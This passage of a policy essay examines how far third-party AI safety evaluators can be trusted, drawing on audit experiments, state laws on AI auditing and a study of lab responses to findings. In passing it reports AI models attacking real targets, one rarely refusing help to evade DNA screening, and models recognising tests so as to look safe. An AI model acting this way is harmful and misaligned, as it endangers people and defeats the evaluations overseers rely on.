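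Duflo and colleagues found that auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one. An evaluator's honesty, the *h* in the Bayesian formula, therefore depends partly on the arrangement the evaluator works under, so a reader who knows only the name will have trouble estimating it.

The experiment cannot show which part of the reform mattered most, because the researchers introduced the parts together. The higher fee of 45,000 rupees may have mattered for reasons unrelated to bias. Plants had been paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors had probably skipped measurements.

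*Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits* reports a recent behavioural experiment on audits of how responsibly suppliers behave. Auditors were more lenient when the supplier had both chosen and paid them, especially if the evidence suggested bad practices, but not when the supplier had only paid them. The chosen auditors were no more likely to believe that the supplier behaved well, so the researchers suspect that they were returning a favour.

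If this applies to AI, taking a lab's money is a smaller problem for evaluators than depending on its goodwill. METR takes no payment from labs and Apollo does, but both need labs to invite them. METR has admitted that wanting to stay on good terms with AI companies affected how it drafted and redacted its OpenAI report, which is the kind of pressure the experiment would lead us to expect. However, a one-time payment in an experiment may matter less than income an evaluator needs every year.

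AI evaluators also have a reason to be honest that Gujarat's auditors lacked. The regulator there barely looked at most audits because it assumed they were inaccurate. METR and Apollo publish under their own names for expert readers, who may remember a bad report. But those readers have nothing like a second pollution reading to check a report against, so a slightly lenient evaluator could probably go undetected for years.

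### Warnings as candour or marketing

Labs publicise danger as well as safety. On 10 June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become "undeniable", and used the company's own Mythos as the main example. Just Security reports that Amodei called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other risks. The American restrictions on Anthropic's models came two days later.

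Yann LeCun responded, "One reaps what one sows". Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, agreed that Anthropic had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature in Washington", but called the order a significant escalation in the politicisation of AI. Both were commenting on what the warnings had led to, and their remarks aren't evidence about whether the warnings were true.

A lab's warning is a statement against interest only if it harms the lab. Anthropic's warnings hurt it by encouraging officials to regulate it, but they also advertised its product, and compulsory testing would probably burden a small competitor more than a large company. General warnings are therefore weak evidence of Anthropic's honesty. Its confirmation in October that Mythos had acted against real people and organisations is stronger evidence, because it was specific and embarrassing, and others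 could check it.

Other critics take the danger seriously and object to Anthropic's conduct. In November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so a shared bias is unlikely to explain why they agreed. But they were judging Anthropic's public conduct and had not tested its models together, so the hundreds of extra signatures add much less evidence than hundreds of separate investigations would.

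Anthropic says outside testing should be compulsory. GovAI reports that Amodei said in September that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. The evaluators' findings could help answer the charge of hypocrisy, but only if Anthropic lets them examine how it uses AI to build its next models.

### Readers who can make a weak test costly

Expert readers give labs some reason to be rigorous. OpenAI amended Astra's system card six days after release and later corrected its HealthBench scores, which it would have had little reason to do if nobody checked. Investors are less able to apply this pressure. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 people who work in venture capital. Of these, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 27% felt they had in-house expertise on the subject, and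 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Investors like these would have to rely on an evaluator's name even if they cared about the quality of its work.

Lawsuits can expose the evidence behind a safety claim. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A respected evaluator's name will not help a company much in court if the company's own records show that it ignored the evaluator's findings. But the threat of a lawsuit can also discourage a company from looking for problems, because a risk it documented and did not address may hurt it more in court than one it never recorded.

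An insurer that covered a lab against such claims would lose money by relying on a weak test, so it would have good reason to ask how the evaluator did the work. It could also charge more if the answers were poor. It is unclear how much insurers do this with the leading AI labs.

### What the law requires

Some governments have begun to require outside evaluation, but the duties differ widely.

| Rule | What it requires | Status |
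|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Qualified independent evaluators test the models | Covers companies that sign it |
| California SB 53 | Large developers publish how they use outside assessors | Law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers publish how they use outside assessors and hire an auditor every year | Law |
| California SB 813 | The state sets criteria for official verifiers by 2028 | Law, but labs need not hire one |
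| California AB 1405 | Auditors register before selling audits of compliance with state law | Law, with registration compulsory from 2029 |
| US FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers undergo outside audits | Bill in Congress |

GovAI quotes the relevant duties in the EU Code and the Illinois law. The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer complies with the law, which requires developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks. A good audit could therefore confirm that a developer had followed a weak framework.

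SB 53's publication duty applies to companies that train very large models and have revenue above $500 million, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that because companies have most of the technical expertise, the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies powers to verify their claims. This makes disclosure compulsory but leaves much of the choice of tests and testers to the labs.

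California's two newer laws deal more directly with evaluators. SB 813 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) tells the state to consider whether a verifier has enough technical expertise and is free from control by the company it assesses. The company may pay the verifier at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the findings. The company may also choose its verifier, although the social-audit experiment suggests that letting companies choose their auditors causes more leniency than letting them pay the auditors.

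Under SB 813, designating a verifier does not mean the state endorses any AI system, and the agency must state prominently on its website that publishing its criteria is not an endorsement either. Customers may still read "state-designated verifier" as a sign of approval. The law also treats an audit that meets the standards as relevant, but not conclusive, in a lawsuit. This gives labs a reason to hire a verifier voluntarily, though how strong a reason will depend on how closely judges examine the audit.

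AB 1405 bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), would have extended this ban for 12 months after the audit. The final version lets people report misconduct by auditors and protects employee whistleblowers. It also prohibits audits by anyone whose financial or other ties would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

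OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared conflicting state and national rules, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI risked little by its support, since SB 813 obliges no lab to do anything. The Alliance also objected that SB 813 set few objective minimum qualifications for verifiers. This criticism is fair because an official title without demanding criteria would add to an evaluator's reputation without improving its work.

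Stronger rules may follow. MLex (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by a Democrat and a Republican, would override some state laws on the same subject. In November, California's government published recommendations for compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment, with the state setting the baseline standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If California adopted these recommendations, evaluators would depend less on labs inviting them.

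Even compulsory audits can achieve little. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The paper warns that a badly designed audit system could do more to protect AI companies than the public.

### Do labs act on what evaluators find?

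An independent, thorough evaluation may not make a model any safer if the lab ignores the results. For *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Stephen Casper and colleagues looked for public evidence of how companies responded to such evaluations. They collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classed 211 of these findings as unfavourable to an identifiable model or developer and as pointing to a possible safety hazard by the labs' own published standards.

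Of the 211 findings, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of those 179, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding. A response could be a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

Labs may have acted on some of the 86% of serious findings counted as having no response. A company that fixed a problem quietly, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Companies may also have good reasons for silence, such as when describing a fix would help attackers get around it. Casper co-wrote GovAI's case for embedded assessments, so he has a stake in showing that current arrangements fall short.

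Labs have clearly acted on evaluators' findings in some cases. In the autumn of 2026, too late for the study, OpenAI replaced an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, after SecureBio found that it rarely refused to help people evade DNA screening. However, SecureBio found the problem before release, when it was probably easier and less embarrassing to fix.

The Belfer Center figures still matter for how labs communicate. A lab can cite an outside evaluation as soon as the test is over, and readers usually cannot find out whether it acted on the results, so it gets much of the credibility without having to fix the problems found. A short public list of findings and responses in each system card would change that, with very little downside except where the details were dangerous.

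### Making a name depend on the work

The Gujarat reform suggests that labs should not choose their own evaluators. Stein and colleagues propose appointing auditors from a pool according to their expertise, and funding outside evaluation through a mix of public money and industry fees. Labs could then no longer reward lenient evaluators with more work.

Randomly assigning evaluators would be harder for AI than for factories. Brundage and colleagues describe a small number of specialised private evaluators, so there may be only one or two competent candidates for a test on biological weapons. Drawing from a larger pool would give some tests to people who could not do them well. The lab would also have to show its secrets to an organisation it had not chosen. Proper evaluations would also cost more, as they did in Gujarat, where the new fee was nearly double what plants had been paying.

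Governments could run the most sensitive tests themselves and leave simpler ones to private firms under public supervision, as Stein and colleagues recommend. They estimate that public bodies in places as large as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of staff. Public evaluators would not depend on labs for income, but they would be exposed to political pressure, which has damaged the CDC's reputation.

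Back-checks would give evaluators a reason to be careful regardless of who chose them. If each reading had a 20% chance of being checked, an auditor who falsified ten readings would have an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked. An AI evaluator might do only four large evaluations a year, and at the same rate there would be a 59% chance that at least one was checked. Raising that to 89% would mean repeating about 43% of the evaluations. Labs would also have to keep every tested version of a model available, which OpenAI had not done for the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

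Repeating a test would reveal careless or invented results, but not that the test was a poor measure of danger. Two evaluators could correctly report that a model behaved well, and both miss that it had recognised the test. Paying evaluators for accuracy has the same weakness, because somebody has to know the right answer, which in AI may only become clear after an accident.

Continuous access would let evaluators see more than a pre-release test can show. GovAI recommends giving the lab only a narrow right to remove sensitive material from the evaluators' public reports, and requiring it to publish which recommendations it accepted and how it plans to carry them out. GovAI acknowledges that the arrangement would take staff time and could expose trade secrets or legal problems. Evaluators who spend months in a lab's offices may also come to like the people there, and the social-audit experiment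 suggests that goodwill can make an auditor lenient without changing what the auditor believes.

Labs could also commit in advance to act on particular results, as Stein and colleagues recommend. Suppose a lab promised not to release a model if AISI found that it attacked real targets in more than a stated share of runs. "Tested by AISI" would then mean that the model had met a known standard, much as FDA approval does for a drug. The lab could no longer release the model first and argue about the result later. If the test wrongly failed one safe model in twenty, the lab would also have to delay those models, while competitors that had promised nothing could release theirs.
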